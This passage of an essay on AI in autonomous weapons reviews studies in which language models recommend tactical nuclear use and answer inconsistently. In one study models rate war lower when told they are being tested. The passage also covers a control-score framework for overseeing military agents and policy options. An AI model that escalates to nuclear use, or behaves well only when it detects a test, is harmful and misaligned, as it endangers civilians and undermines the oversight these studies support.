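*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Small models, the kind that might run on a vehicle's own computer, had legal violation rates of nearly 70%. Compressing models to save memory made their decisions much worse, while asking them to reason before answering reduced violations. The finding about small models is the most relevant to munitions, which cannot rely on a radio link to a larger model.

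In Payne's tournament, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in between 64% and 86% of its games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

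These results have limitations. The tournament was small, every game had a winner, and no humans played for comparison. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios themselves. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. The researchers wrote more than 9,500 versions of 151 scenarios and put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23%.

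Part of the gap between the two studies again comes from how they count. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. Much of the rest may come from Payne's setup, in which each model faced an opponent that could threaten it and strike back.

For weapon control, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found matters more than the averages. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models recommended nuclear threats or use about 10% of the time when advising the United States and 31% when advising North Korea, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models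 one nuclear decision and changed only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

The benchmark shows that a commander who asks a model a question only once may get advice that the same model would not repeat. It includes no human answers, so it cannot show whether models are less consistent than staff officers.

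Models may also behave differently in use than they do in tests. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 combinations of circumstances. Adding a sentence that told the model this was a test of alignment with human values cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models afterwards.

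That sentence was much more explicit than the clues in a real trial, and the result does not show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. But testers still have good reason to run each trial both with and without signs that it is a test, and to investigate any large difference. All these studies used general-purpose models, so armed forces would also have to repeat the tests on the versions they adapt.

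### A proposed framework for military agents

Sahoo proposes measuring human control continuously during a mission, using six scores between 0 and 1:

- how closely the agent's reading of its instructions matches what the operator meant;
- how far corrections change its behaviour;
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's;
- how much of its budget for irreversible actions remains;
- how recently it reported its state;
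- what share of the swarm still responds and behaves coherently.

The overall "control quality score" is the lowest of the six. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.4 and 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they switch to a preset safe behaviour. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, so the agent cannot reason its way around them.

The budget is a consequence limit, because it counts irreversible actions whatever the agent's reasons for them. For the munitions, each attack might use one unit of a budget of six. The score for recent contact would cause more problems, because it falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a chosen period. If that period were the munitions' three minutes, the score would drop below 0.6 after 72 seconds without contact, and the munitions would have to stop attacking. Sahoo acknowledges that an enemy could lower the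 scores to disable a force, and calls this "denial-of-governance".

The framework is still untested. Sahoo demonstrates it only on an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones receive false sensor data. The overall score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, then recovers to 0.86 after the commander resets one drone's beliefs. This recovery is inconsistent with the score for the remaining budget, which falls to 0.71 and cannot rise by itself because irreversible actions only accumulate. An overall score of 0.86 would be possible only if the commander enlarged the budget, which the scenario does not include.

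Sahoo also accepts that the six measures need calibration and that researchers still have to evaluate the workload for operators. The score for instructions may be the hardest to calibrate, because it requires a number for how far apart two meanings are. It would be much easier to try the part of the framework in which the system occasionally sends an agent a small, harmless correction that looks like a routine order, to check that it still obeys.

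### What to do about weapons that may surprise their users

The Red Cross has proposed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The case for it follows from the legal duties of attackers, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon might do cannot properly judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive. A ban would also apply before such a weapon had hurt anyone.

It is hard to decide which weapons are unpredictable. Scharre points out that a complex system may be predictable and safe in most conditions, but that verifying its behaviour in all of them is a problem. The munitions, for example, did far better in clear daylight than against decoys. Banning them altogether would also prevent their use in clear daylight. The experts now drafting the UN text could instead prohibit launches outside the conditions in which a weapon has passed its tests. Verifying compliance would be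 hard, particularly for language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that no method exists for checking whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

A narrower proposal is to keep generative AI, which includes language models, out of weapon control because these models are inconsistent and, as Boulanin (2025) emphasises in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, there are no reliable ways to evaluate them. Davidovic adds that an AI agent takes over much of the initiative and interpretation, so the person who approves an attack is judging the agent's account of the situation. The proposal has a partial precedent. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

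In 2025, Boulanin thought the risks of generative AI in weapons appeared to outweigh the benefits, but he doubts that major powers would agree to avoid it or trust one another to keep to a pause. Davidovic argues that using some agents in lethal decisions cannot be justified, but she also considers a ban unrealistic. Excluding generative AI could also lead to more deaths. Boulanin suggests that models able to interpret whole scenes might help weapons recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, which the munitions' classifier cannot do. One sensible limit would be to let such a model veto an attack but never propose or approve one. Its unexpected errors would then let launchers escape but would not add wrong attacks. Neither excluding generative AI nor limiting it to vetoes would fix the classifier, which is not generative.

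Supporters of faster fielding reply that delay also leads to deaths. Suppose enemy launchers shoot down one two-seat aircraft a week, and the munitions would prevent those losses. Eight aircrew could then die during a month of trials. Boulanin notes that Ukraine has relaxed its certification of new systems since the war began, so that start-ups can field AI quickly. A country fighting an invasion has good reason to accept risks that it would refuse in peacetime.

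But a force that skips the trials does not know how much risk it is accepting. Skipping them also shifts danger from aircrew to civilians in the area where the munitions operate. The case for speed is strongest where few civilians are present, and a force could start using the munitions there without waiting for evidence about more difficult areas.

The most defensible course seems to be starting with such narrow uses and widening them as evidence accumulates. The force might first launch four munitions at a time over empty desert, in clear daylight and with a working radio link. If errors are independent, 75 such launches without a wrong attack would support an error rate below 1 in 100 in those conditions. The force could then change one condition, such as the number of munitions. Troops would get a useful weapon early, and most surprises would happen where they could do little harm.

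The main objection is that each widening creates a new situation, and the enemy may change its methods between steps. Commanders under pressure will also be tempted to widen quickly and narrow slowly. The force should therefore keep a tight consequence limit at each new step until it has evidence from that step. It should also go back a step after any attack it cannot explain, without waiting for an investigation. For example, if a munition struck a farm machine in a new valley and nobody knew why, the force would return to the desert for the next launch.
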